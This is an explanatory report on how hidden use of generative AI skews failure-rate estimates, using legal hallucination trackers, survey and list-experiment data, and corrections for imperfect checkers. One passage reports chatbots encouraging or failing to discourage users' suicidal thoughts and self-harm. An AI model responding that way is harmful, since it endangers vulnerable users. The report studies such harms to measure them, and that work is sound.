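# How hidden AI use distorts estimates of how often AI fails in practice

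## What a failure rate is, and where concealment enters it

Generative AI models that write text on request make mistakes ranging from a wrong date to an invented court case. Lawyers, scientists, companies and public bodies use these models for work that other people rely on, and some researchers and volunteers keep public lists of known mistakes. The length of those lists doesn't show how often AI fails, because many people who use AI do not say so. AI-assisted work (a document or other product that someone made partly or wholly with a generative model, whether or not anyone says so) often becomes known as AI-assisted only because someone found an error in it. Uses that went well therefore mostly stay hidden, as do the failures that nobody caught.

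A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of AI-assisted works examined. Concealment removes cases from both the numerator and the denominator, but rarely in the same proportion, which distorts the rate.

### From a draft to a database entry

On April 9, 2026, the large New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, the firm wrote to the judge that the motion contained AI "hallucinations", by which it meant invented cases, misquotations and nonexistent sources (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

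The letter describes most of the sequence. Someone working on the motion used AI without following the firm's rules, which required lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The tool produced false citations, and the firm's ordinary citation review, a separate safeguard, missed them, along with other errors that the firm attributed at least partly to people. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner then noticed the problem and raised it, and the firm that prepared the motion attributed some of the errors to AI.

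Damien Charlotin then added the motion to his tracker, a public list of known AI failures that covers legal decisions about AI-invented material. His entry records two fabricated cases, one false quotation and one misrepresented case, and lists the AI tool as "Unidentified". The AI Incident Database, a general list of AI harms, also has an entry for the motion, *Incident 1558*, which is supported by three news reports.

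If any link had been missing, the entry would not exist. The motion would have looked like any other if opposing counsel had not checked it. Even after the check, the firm could have called every mistake clerical, and then the court would have received a correction that no tracker had reason to list. That explanation would not have seemed strange, because the schedule of corrections covers dozens of page numbers, dates and quotations, and it does not sort the corrections to the motion itself by origin.

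*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general path from harm to database entry as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, make a record that survives, and get the record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Only a share of cases passes each stage, so the fraction that ends up in the database is the product of those shares. The biases at each stage also, in the paper's words, "compound multiplicatively".

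Attribution, the judgment that an error came from AI rather than a person, can remain unsettled even after everyone agrees that there was an error. In 2026, the written record of a decision to continue prosecuting a child in England relied on a Court of Appeal ruling that does not exist. The child's lawyers discovered the error, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called the matter "unsatisfactory" but said it did not affect the outcome. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer during an internet search. The prosecutor said she had meant a different, real ruling from fifteen years earlier, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (Закон і Бізнес, 2026), which cites the Guardian's story.

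That is probably an AI failure, but an editor has to decide. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, lists confirmed, suspected and disputed cases together and warns that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI. Such a count can include errors that people made without AI and miss AI errors that were mistaken for human ones. The missed errors are probably the larger group, because an author who did not disclose using AI has good reason to blame a typing mistake.

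### Three rates that go by one name

Suppose that 1% of the citations a model writes are fabricated, meaning that they refer to a case or paper that does not exist. That 1% is a *model error rate*, the share of a model's outputs, or of items in them, that are wrong before anyone checks them. If a brief has 20 citations and the errors are independent, the probability that the model's draft contains at least one fabricated citation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

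Suppose a lawyer now checks the draft and catches nine in ten false citations. Each citation then has a 0.1% chance of being false and staying in, and about 2% of briefs reach the court with at least one false citation. This 2% is the *surviving error rate*, the share of AI-assisted works that still contain an AI error when they reach a court, journal, client or the public. It depends on the user as much as on the model. With the same model and the same 1% chance that a citation is false, a lawyer who checks nothing has a surviving error rate of 18%, and one who catches 99 in 100 false citations has a rate of 0.2%.

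A *recorded failure* is an error that someone found, attributed to AI and entered in a database or tracker. Suppose 100,000 AI-assisted filings reach the courts and 2,000 of them contain an AI error. If the detection probability, the chance that someone other than the author notices the error, is 25%, then 500 of the flawed filings are noticed. Someone attributes the error to AI in half of those, and a tracker records 40% of the resulting 250, which adds 100 entries. The tracker has recorded one flawed filing in twenty, but a reader can't tell from the 100 entries whether there were 200 flawed filings, 2,000 or 20,000.

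### Which way the bias runs

The size of the gap depends on the chain. Its direction depends on what happens to the successes, which have a chain of their own: a lawyer mentions in an interview that AI drafted a winning brief, or a filing carries a disclosure. Let N be the number of AI-assisted works and p the surviving error rate. Let d_F be the chance that a failed use becomes known as AI use, and d_S the same chance for a successful use. Then:

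known failures = N × p × d_F

known successes = N × (1 − p) × d_S

Dividing one by the other gives the odds of failure among the uses that people know about:

apparent odds = [p / (1 − p)] × (d_F / d_S)

The apparent odds are the true odds times d_F/d_S, so they don't depend on N or on the overall amount of secrecy. If failures and successes came to light equally often, even very rarely, the known uses would be a small but fair sample. But d_F is normally larger than d_S, because an invented case can reveal that a brief's author used AI, while a sound brief drafted with AI looks like any other sound brief. The known uses therefore normally show a higher failure rate than all uses taken together.

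For example, if courts receive 1,000,000 filings, of which 100,000 are AI-assisted, and p is 2%, d_F is 5% and d_S is 1%, then 2,000 of the AI-assisted filings are flawed and 98,000 are sound. The AI use becomes known in 100 of the flawed filings and 980 of the sound ones.

| What someone divides | Result |
|---|---|
| Known failures by known AI uses (100 / 1,080) | 9.3% |
| Known failures by all filings (100 / 1,000,000) | 0.01% |
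| Known failures by all AI-assisted filings (100 / 100,000) | 0.1% |
| All failures by all AI-assisted filings (2,000 / 100,000) | 2% |

The 9.3% figure is more than four times too high, and the 0.01% figure is 200 times too low. The lower figure is off by a factor of 20 because most failures never surface, and by another factor of 10 because nine in ten filings involved no AI. A critic of AI can quote 9.3% and a vendor can quote 0.01% without either making a mistake in arithmetic. Knowing the number of AI-assisted filings would raise the lower figure only to 0.1%, which is still 20 times too low.

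Without assumptions about d_F and d_S, the 1,080 known uses establish very little. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends that incident databases use the bounds Charles Manski developed for data with missing cases. These bounds widen as the unreported fraction grows. Here 98,920 uses are unknown, so the same reasoning puts the surviving error rate anywhere between 0.1% (if all the unknown uses were fine) and 99% (if all of them failed). Any narrower range requires information or assumptions from outside the record.

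More disclosure of AI use, without more checking, can turn the overestimate among known uses into an underestimate. The formula assumes that once people know of a use, they also know how it turned out, and disclosure can break that assumption. Suppose a tenth of users declare their AI use whatever the quality of the work, and nobody checks declared filings harder than others. Known uses rise to roughly 11,000, while the number of caught failures stays at 100. The apparent rate falls to 0.9%, less than half the true rate, because 190 declared filings with unnoticed errors are counted as successes.

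Epidemiologists face the same problem early in an outbreak, when they estimate the case-fatality risk, the chance that an infected person dies, from a list of known patients. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, explain that mild cases are less likely to be listed than severe ones, so the risk among listed cases is too high. The algebra is the same for AI use, with failures in place of deaths. Their remedies all need data from outside the list. One remedy estimates the conditional probability of each step from infection to seeing a doctor, entering hospital and dying, using the source that covers that step best, and then multiplies these probabilities.

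A cleaner remedy is to check everyone in a group. *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* calls confirmed cases "the tip of the iceberg" and describes how Nishiura and colleagues estimated the number of unconfirmed infections from the 565 Japanese residents whom their government flew out of Wuhan in early 2020. Physicians interviewed every one of them on arrival, sick or not. The counterpart for AI is an audit sample, a set of works that someone draws at random and checks in full whether or not anyone suspected them.

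Lipsitch and colleagues also describe a bias in the opposite direction. Deaths lag behind cases, so the latest fatality rates are too low in a growing epidemic. With a three-week lag and cases doubling every two weeks, they are too low by a factor of about 2.8. AI errors also take time to surface. Those in the bankruptcy motion came to light after nine days, but the English prosecutor's record dated from April 2026 and her office didn't disclose it to the defense until October. If AI use grows quickly, a good share of this year's failures won't enter the trackers until next year, and dividing this year's entries by this year's use will underestimate the failure rate.

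### What a rising count can mean

Suppose opposing lawyers start running every citation through a database, and d_F doubles from 5% to 10%. The tracker now gains 200 entries instead of 100, and the share of failures among known uses rises from 9.3% to 17%, even though the surviving error rate is still 2% and judges receive no more bad briefs than before. Better detection can also hide an improvement. If p halves while d_F doubles, the tracker shows no change even though AI-assisted filings have become twice as reliable.

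Santoro (2026) describes the general problem in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. The count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. He identifies self-driving cars as the one field that largely avoids the problem, because regulators see both the number of crashes and the miles driven.

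Most other uses of AI have no record comparable to mileage, and people do not agree on what unit to count. Santoro's example is medicine. The denominator could be every output of a model, including the hundreds that may be generated unseen during one hospital stay. It could be every clinical decision in which a doctor responded to an AI recommendation, which hospitals could log but mostly do not. Or it could be every patient encounter in which some AI system was active, which is easy to approximate but very coarse. Each choice gives a different rate for the same set of harms. Law has the same choice on a smaller scale. One fabricated citation in a brief with 20 citations is one failure per 20 citations or one per brief, and a rate per lawyer would be different again.

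The number of failures can rise while the failure rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbots encouraged these or failed to discourage them. After duplicates and general trend stories were removed, one public database held one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, which they counted as one harm in the first year and four in the second, an apparent fourfold increase. From company figures and usage data, they estimated that bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while the relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. On those numbers, the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The levels are rough, since the estimate applies OpenAI's published percentages to every other chatbot, and the database counts injuries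 and deaths, not conversations. But a reader with only the database would have wrongly concluded that the rate was rising.

They respond to poor data by comparing periods instead of trusting levels, because a stable bias cancels out. This works if d_F stays constant, but that is hard to assume in the courts, where each publicized failure gives opponents in later cases a reason to look for others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) faces the same problem. It finds that AI usage is rising substantially faster than an index of incidents, but treats this only as a directional result, partly because companies have reputational reasons to keep their failures quiet. Incidents per use equal p times d_F, so a fall in the ratio may mean that systems have improved or that a growing share of use is inside firms that don't disclose failures.

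*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogs publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, says that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence. It notes that "controls that hold are seldom reported", so d_S in the notation above is close to zero.

### When the checker makes mistakes too

Even if someone solves the selection problem and checks a fair sample of works, the checker will make errors of its own, whether it is a program, an AI model or a hurried person. Its sensitivity is the share of true errors that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags, and its specificity is one minus that rate.

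The share of works that get a flag is then a mixture of hits and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If 200 of 10,000 filings contain a fabricated citation, a checker with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will flag 180 of the 200 bad filings and 490 of the 9,800 good ones, 670 in all. The raw failure rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged filings are good. Correcting for the checker's error rates gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%.

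The raw figure can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI models that grade other models' answers, and shows that an imperfect judge overstates low shares and understates high ones. For the checker here, the raw figure is too high when the true share is below one third and too low when it is above. AI errors in finished work should usually be rarer than that, so false alarms tend to outnumber missed errors, unless the checker hardly ever raises a false alarm.

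The correction is also only as accurate as the two numbers that go into it. If the false positive rate in the example is 6% instead of 5%, the same 670 flags imply a true share of 0.8%. If it is 4%, they imply 3.1%, nearly four times as much. People have to measure these two numbers by labeling items by hand. In one setting that Lee and colleagues work through, it takes about 200 labeled items to get a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide, and a ten-point interval is too wide to be useful when the rate is 2%.

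A checker can be so weak that its results can't be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that monitored working transaction agents and had a sensitivity of about 0.2. On one batch it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged share is zero, the correction formula returns zero or a negative number, whatever the true failure rate. Correction can also mislead when two models are compared. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), an analyst who applies the same accuracy figures to both models can rank them in the wrong order if the judge grades one more accurately than the other.

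None of this corrects for selection. A perfect checker applied to the 1,080 known AI uses in the court example would give a failure rate of 9.3%, which is correct for those 1,080 but not necessarily for all AI uses.

### Who needs which rate

A forecaster may not need the surviving error rate. Predicting how many decisions a tracker will list by the end of next year requires only the product N × p × d_F, and past entries are decent evidence about it. Predicting how much damage AI errors will do requires N and p, with the effect of d_F removed. The tracker's growth curve is a poor basis for forecasting damage because it also depends on d_F.

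A court deciding whether its clerks should check citations needs to know what share of all incoming filings contains a false one. In the example, AI accounts for 2,000 such filings in a million, or 0.2%, so a clerk would check an average of 500 filings to find one with a false citation from AI. Human errors add to that share and matter equally here, because a nonexistent case misleads a judge whoever invented it. A court considering an AI disclosure rule instead needs to compare the surviving error rate of AI-assisted filings with the error rate of filings that people wrote unaided, and a tracker of AI failures provides neither rate.

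A model developer needs the model error rate for each task, measured before users have corrected the output. Records of public failures are nearly useless for this, because careful users fix a model's errors before anyone else sees them, while careless users let through enough to make a good model look bad. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure does harm, and says that measuring the first requires either tests before release or logs of near misses, which are failures that someone caught before they had any effect. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, but there is nothing similar for lawyers' drafts. In the earlier numbers, the model produced 18 briefs in 100 with a fabricated citation, and 2 of those reached the court uncorrected. The other 16 would be the most useful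 to the developer, but they are recorded only in the files of the lawyers who fixed them.

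## How many people hide their use of AI, and why

Turning a count of AI failures into a rate requires knowing how many AI-assisted works exist. Asking the people who made them gives too low a count, because many keep quiet about using AI or deny it. Anonymous surveys seem to miss between a fifth and three-quarters of users, while the signed declarations that scientific journals require miss nearly all of them.

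### Asking people directly

Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates for *Underreporting of AI use*, presented at a conference in April 2026. About 60% of the students said they used AI, and about 90% said their peers did. The researchers then asked 98 undergraduates in a separate online survey what explained the gap. According to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*, most pointed to shame and worries about looking incompetent.

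In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas estimates that close to 90% of students actually use AI, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops from the back of his own classroom. His estimate is probably too confident. The Hechinger Report, an education news organization, describes the rival explanation that students may overestimate how many of their peers use AI, just as they often overestimate how much their peers drink.

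The wording matters too. By The Hechinger Report's account, 90% of respondents said they believed that the *average student* on campus uses AI. If the true share is 60%, the average student does use AI, and every respondent could correctly have said so. The answers about frequency are harder to explain this way, because students most often put their own use at zero to one day a week, while their median answer for peers was four to five days. Still, the safest reading is that at least 60% of these students used AI, and nobody knows how many more did.

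Between November 2024 and January 2025, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). More than half of the workers admitted that they concealed their use of AI at work, and they often presented AI output as their own, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are your employees lying to you?*. Only 58% of the workers intentionally use AI at work, according to the summary on Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, so the concealment figure presumably covers only those who use it. The figure is probably too low, since someone who hides AI from an employer may also hide it from a survey. It also doesn't measure how many documents are involved, because a person who once failed to mention AI may count the same as a person who hides it every day.

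Few people admit to using AI when it breaks a rule. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* describes a 2026 survey of more than 6,000 students at UK universities. Among habitual AI users, 5.2% admitted using it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew they were not allowed to. Kapoor, writing for the University of California, reports that at least 9% of AI-using students in another study admitted to cheating with it.

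### Hiding the answer in a list

A list experiment lets people admit to something without the researcher learning which of them did. One randomly chosen group sees a list of harmless statements, and another group sees the same list plus the sensitive statement. Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others, the difference between the two groups' averages is the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

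Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements are true of them, on 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. One group saw only harmless statements, such as having received a top grade or planning to take summer courses, and agreed with 1.821 of them on average. The other group also saw a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT, and agreed with 2.058 on average. The difference is 0.237, so an estimated 23.7% had cheated. When the researchers asked the first group directly, 9.6% said they had.

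*How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) used a similar design on British undergraduates and found nearly the same gap. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) surveyed a larger group, 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. It used a double list, in which everyone answers two lists and the sensitive statement appears in one of them. The estimate is more precise because each person contributes to both sides of the comparison.

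| Survey | Sensitive statement | Direct question | List experiment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Goto, May 2023 | Cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% (10% to 37%) |
| Newton, August 2024 | Cheated with AI in the last 12 months | 8.9% | 21.9% (9% to 35%) |
| Sehgal and colleagues, July 2026 | Used AI to help complete a Prolific study | 11.3% | 14.2% (10% to 19%) |

Each of the two student gaps is only about two standard errors, so either could be due to chance, though that is less likely because both studies found the same thing. The gap among Prolific workers could easily be due to chance. One likely reason for the difference between students and workers is the wording, since the students had to admit to cheating and the workers only to getting help.

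People also disagree about what the word "cheat" covers, and no survey technique fixes that. In response to Newton's direct question, another 9.4% said they had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating. One student who had ChatGPT write an essay plan said this wasn't cheating, while another who asked it questions when stuck said that was.

Nguyen and Goto also asked students whether they intended to cheat with ChatGPT in the future, and both survey methods gave an estimate of about 22%. More than twice as many students openly admitted planning to cheat as admitted having done it, perhaps because a university can punish students only for cheating they have already done.

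### Checking the answers against chat logs

Sehgal and colleagues also examined chat histories, which are better evidence than people's answers. A separate group of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated these along with their Prolific records, which together covered 712,930 submissions. An AI model read the chats that took place during a study and judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to a response. By that measure, 68.4% of these workers had used it on at least one study.

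In a follow-up to the survey, 63.4% of respondents said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If those weekly users behaved like the donors, and nobody else had ever used AI on a study, about 43% of the surveyed workers should have said yes (0.634 × 0.684). Only 14% did, even in the list experiment.

Concealment is unlikely to explain all of that. The average donor had about 1,750 submissions on record over up to three years, and AI played a part in only 1% of them, often through a single exchange, so many people could have forgotten. The classifier also made mistakes. It agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 sampled tasks, and one false positive in a long history is enough to count a non-user as a user. Only 13.5% of the donors had AI help on at least 2% of their submissions.

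The gap between 68% of workers and 1% of submissions matters more for estimating a failure rate. Twenty-one people, about 5% of the donors, accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Treating the share of people who use AI as the share of work that involves it would make the denominator here 68 times too large and the failure rate 68 times too low. That is a much bigger error than believing everyone who denied using AI.

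### Declarations in journals, and whether rules raise them

Far fewer people disclose their AI use in a journal, where the declaration carries their name. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 highly ranked journals. In January 2025, about 70% of them had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of those policies (3,556) allowed AI but required authors to disclose it, and only 27 journals banned it.

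He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI in writing, and found them in 76, or about 0.1%. To estimate how much AI writing there was, they compared the frequencies of adjectives in abstracts with the patterns typical of human and AI text, and worked out which mixture of the two fitted best. This method gives an estimate for a group of papers but cannot classify any single paper. In the first quarter of 2025, 0.43% of papers included a statement of AI use, while the estimated share of AI-assisted papers was roughly 17%, about 40 times higher.

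Journal rules that require authors to declare AI use don't seem to have made them much more likely to do so. Two-thirds of the 76 declarations appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of journals have one. If the sampled papers were spread across journals in roughly the same way, authors declared AI use no more often where a rule required it. The AI share also grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one, as expected given that most policies permit AI.

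That comparison rests on only 76 papers. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some authors may have submitted their papers before the rule existed. They searched the methods and acknowledgments sections, but a few journals collect declarations in cover letters or submission forms that readers never see. Their statistical method can't separate light polishing from drafting, and many authors may not think polishing needs a declaration. The method can also mistake formulaic or non-native English for AI text. All of this could make the gap look larger than it is. But even if the true ratio were ten times smaller, three in four AI-assisted papers would still lack a declaration.

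The share of papers declaring AI use rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. The rules may have contributed, or authors may have become less embarrassed. He and Bu declare that they used several AI models in their analysis and to polish their text.

A conference can get complete disclosure by making it a condition of entry. He and Bu mention the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science at Stanford, which requires authors to list an AI as first author. The total number of papers that used AI is therefore known, and a failure rate can be calculated from it. But the papers come from people who wanted to show what AI can do, so their failure rate may not resemble that of ordinary papers.

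Declared use is therefore a very poor denominator for an error rate. If someone found every AI error in the papers from early 2025 and divided by the number of papers that declared AI use, the rate would be about 40 times too high.

### What admitting it costs

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and others did. A 2024 poster about the same research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, includes a comparison with employees who got help from other sources. Those who got help from AI were still judged more harshly, so the penalty is not just for needing help. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

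In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of Python code and varied only whether its writer was said to have used AI. Engineers who believed the writer had used AI rated the writer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Disclosing AI use also lowers trust, as Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The Transparency Dilemma* across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. According to a summary by the software vendor Datbot, trust fell by 18% among investors who learned that a company had used AI in an advertisement, and by 20% among clients of graphic designers. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology. Whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference. This is a problem for disclosure rules, because authors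 can't expect readers to judge them less harshly for following one.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further when somebody else exposes the AI use. That gives people a reason to own up, but only if exposure is likely enough. Let c be the loss from disclosing, e the larger loss from exposure, and q the chance of exposure. A person who cares only about reputation will keep quiet whenever

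q × e < c

If being caught hiding AI use is twice as bad for someone as admitting it, hiding it is the better choice until the chance of being caught reaches 50%. On Prolific, that chance was close to zero. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the rest. Among the submissions where the chat showed that the study had banned AI, researchers had made a payment decision on 60, and they approved all of them.

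Errors can reveal AI use, so careful users, who leave fewer of them, have the least to gain from disclosing. If they disclose less often as a result, the failure rate among known uses would be even further above the true rate. The effect would be weaker if careful people are also more likely to follow disclosure rules, which is plausible.

Some people who don't mention using AI aren't trying to hide it. Those who think that taking responsibility for accuracy is enough to claim authorship would see nothing to declare. In a survey by a company that sells access to AI models, 71% of respondents held this view, according to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*. The company didn't disclose how it chose its sample, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the view is.

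### Where people are open about AI, or exaggerate it

Whether people hide their AI use depends partly on who would find out. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) is based on interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom hid their AI use from classmates and instructors. One switched browser tabs when a professor was near. But eight of the 19 were comfortable telling close friends or people who were already using AI openly.

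How harshly people judge AI use also depends on the task. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people criticize it far less for practical jobs, such as writing code or organizing schedules, than for social ones. This seems to conflict with the 9% penalty that engineers imposed for AI-assisted code. The engineers may have been harsher because they were judging a colleague's skill at the same task that AI had done.

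Where managers want their staff to use AI, the bias may reverse. Imas predicts that workers in such firms would overstate their use, and that the gap between what they report about themselves and about their peers would reverse too, but he has no data on this. If he is right, a survey in such a firm would make the denominator too large and the failure rate too low, whereas a survey of students ashamed of using AI would do the opposite. Correcting every survey upward for concealment would then make some estimates worse.

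The penalty may also fade. Imas compares AI to the calculator and thinks the shame will be fairly short-lived. If so, reported use will rise over the next few years partly because people are more open about using AI, and failures per reported use could fall even if the work doesn't improve.

### Asking about errors that nobody reported

Surveys that protect respondents could also ask about AI errors that people noticed too late and didn't report. These errors leave no public trace, so trackers can't list them. A list experiment could include the statement "The last AI-assisted document I sent out contained an AI error that I found afterwards and never reported." Asking about the last document gives a rate per document, but analysts would still have to weight the answers by how much each person produces, because a few heavy users can account for most AI-assisted work.

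Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, is another way to ask. As *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) explains, it gives respondents plausible deniability by adding chance to their answers. For example, each person privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and must say yes if the second flip is heads and no if it is tails, whatever the truth is. On average, half of the respondents answer truthfully, a quarter must say yes and a quarter must say no.

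Suppose that the question is whether people use AI at work, and 55% say yes. The forced answers account for 25 percentage points of that. The other 30 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is

(0.55 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 60%

The researcher never learns whether a particular yes came from the coin. The correction is the same as for an imperfect checker with a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%, but the researcher chooses these error rates and so doesn't need to measure them, as long as people follow the instructions.

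The added noise makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the 95% interval around 60% extends about six percentage points on either side, compared with three for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. That may be acceptable for a common behavior like using AI, but unreported errors are probably much rarer. If the true share is 5%, the interval runs from about −0.5% to 10.5%, which includes zero.

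List experiments have the same problem. Nguyen and Goto's subgroup estimates put the share of newly enrolled women who had cheated with ChatGPT at about *minus* 10%, which is noise. Sehgal and colleagues' double list experiment was much more precise, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points from 1,996 people. Narrowing that margin to one point would take roughly 40,000 people.

A larger sample doesn't correct the bias from people who ignore the instructions. In randomized response, some people may refuse to say yes when the coin toss requires it, because it feels like a confession. If a tenth of respondents always say no and the true share is 5%, the yes answers fall from 27.5% to 24.75%, and the estimate becomes −0.5%. In a list experiment, careless answers can raise the estimate instead. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list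 of four, the same difference as if half of them had made the error. If a tenth of respondents answer like this, a true share of 5% is estimated as 9.5%.

Some people get these tasks wrong. In Newton's pilot, many participants failed a practice list in which only the fifth statement was true, because they entered 5 instead of 1 for the number of true statements. He rewrote the instructions before the main survey, and Sehgal and colleagues made everyone complete a worked example correctly before seeing the real lists. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of these techniques, notes that they can also make a question seem more sensitive. Imas points out that randomized response works poorly when people don't want to admit something even to themselves, which could well be true of a mistake they have kept quiet about.

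Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey would give only a lower bound on the surviving error rate, because people can't report errors they never noticed. A lawyer who rechecks old filings may find an invented case and report it, while one who has never looked up a citation would truthfully report none. The most careless users could therefore appear to have the fewest errors.

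## Court trackers: how an invented citation becomes a recorded case

Surveys miss errors that respondents never noticed, but in court other people have reasons to look for them. A lawyer gains an advantage by showing that the other side cited an invented case, and judges often explain in writing what went wrong. Courts therefore leave a better public record of AI errors than most workplaces do. Damien Charlotin's database, the best-known list drawn from that record, contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

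### What the database includes

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began the list in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on AI hallucinations in law. On the database's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, he explains that a court or tribunal must discuss AI use in "more than a passing reference" and must find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side isn't enough. He makes an exception for some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, and calls this "a judgment call on my part". He doesn't try to track all fake citations or all AI use in court filings.

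A few entries fit these rules only loosely. One from Manchester in May 2023 is based on a report in the Law Society Gazette, and Charlotin notes that there may have been no formal decision. Another concerns a Brazilian lawyer who sent an electoral court a fable co-written with ChatGPT, and its description mentions no invented case. Entries also differ greatly in how many errors they list. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, counts as one case although it lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

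Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches, and software that extracts and tags information. He told Robert that he covers the United States especially well because court records are easier to obtain there. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and counted 1,492 cases from the United States out of 2,184, or 68%. That share partly reflects how easy American court records are to search.

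The total also takes a long time to settle. At the end of 2025 it was about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Eleven months later, the list had 2,334 cases, 1,390 from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. Charlotin had therefore added about 230 older cases, so the end-of-2025 count was missing about a quarter of the pre-2026 cases he has now found.

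This delay makes it hard to tell whether the problem is shrinking. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He may be right, but just 86 more cases, an increase of 23%, would bring the third quarter level with the first, and late additions have already raised the end-of-2025 total by a third. The first quarter will probably gain cases too, but fewer, because Charlotin has had longer to find them.

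Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a serious problem, and told Robert that he doesn't see "that many cases, all things considered". The number of entries can't show whether he is right, because they include only people who got caught and whose court then reported it. A law librarian who read many of the decisions for UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found this "somewhat chilling".

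### What "Implied" means

The database has a column for the AI tool, and the most common entry for American lawyers is "Implied". Charlotin told Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, that he uses this when the court suspects AI but no party has confessed to using it. In an Australian appeal from May 2023, for example, the judges wrote that a man without a lawyer had cited authorities that did not exist and may have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. "Unidentified" usually means that someone admitted using AI but didn't say which tool, as with Sullivan & Cromwell's motion.

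Vaquill counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 321 were "Implied", 145 were "Unidentified" and only 117, or 20%, named a tool. That share may be falling. A year earlier, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford examined 114 American lawyer cases from the same database for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found that 34 of them, or 30%, named a tool.

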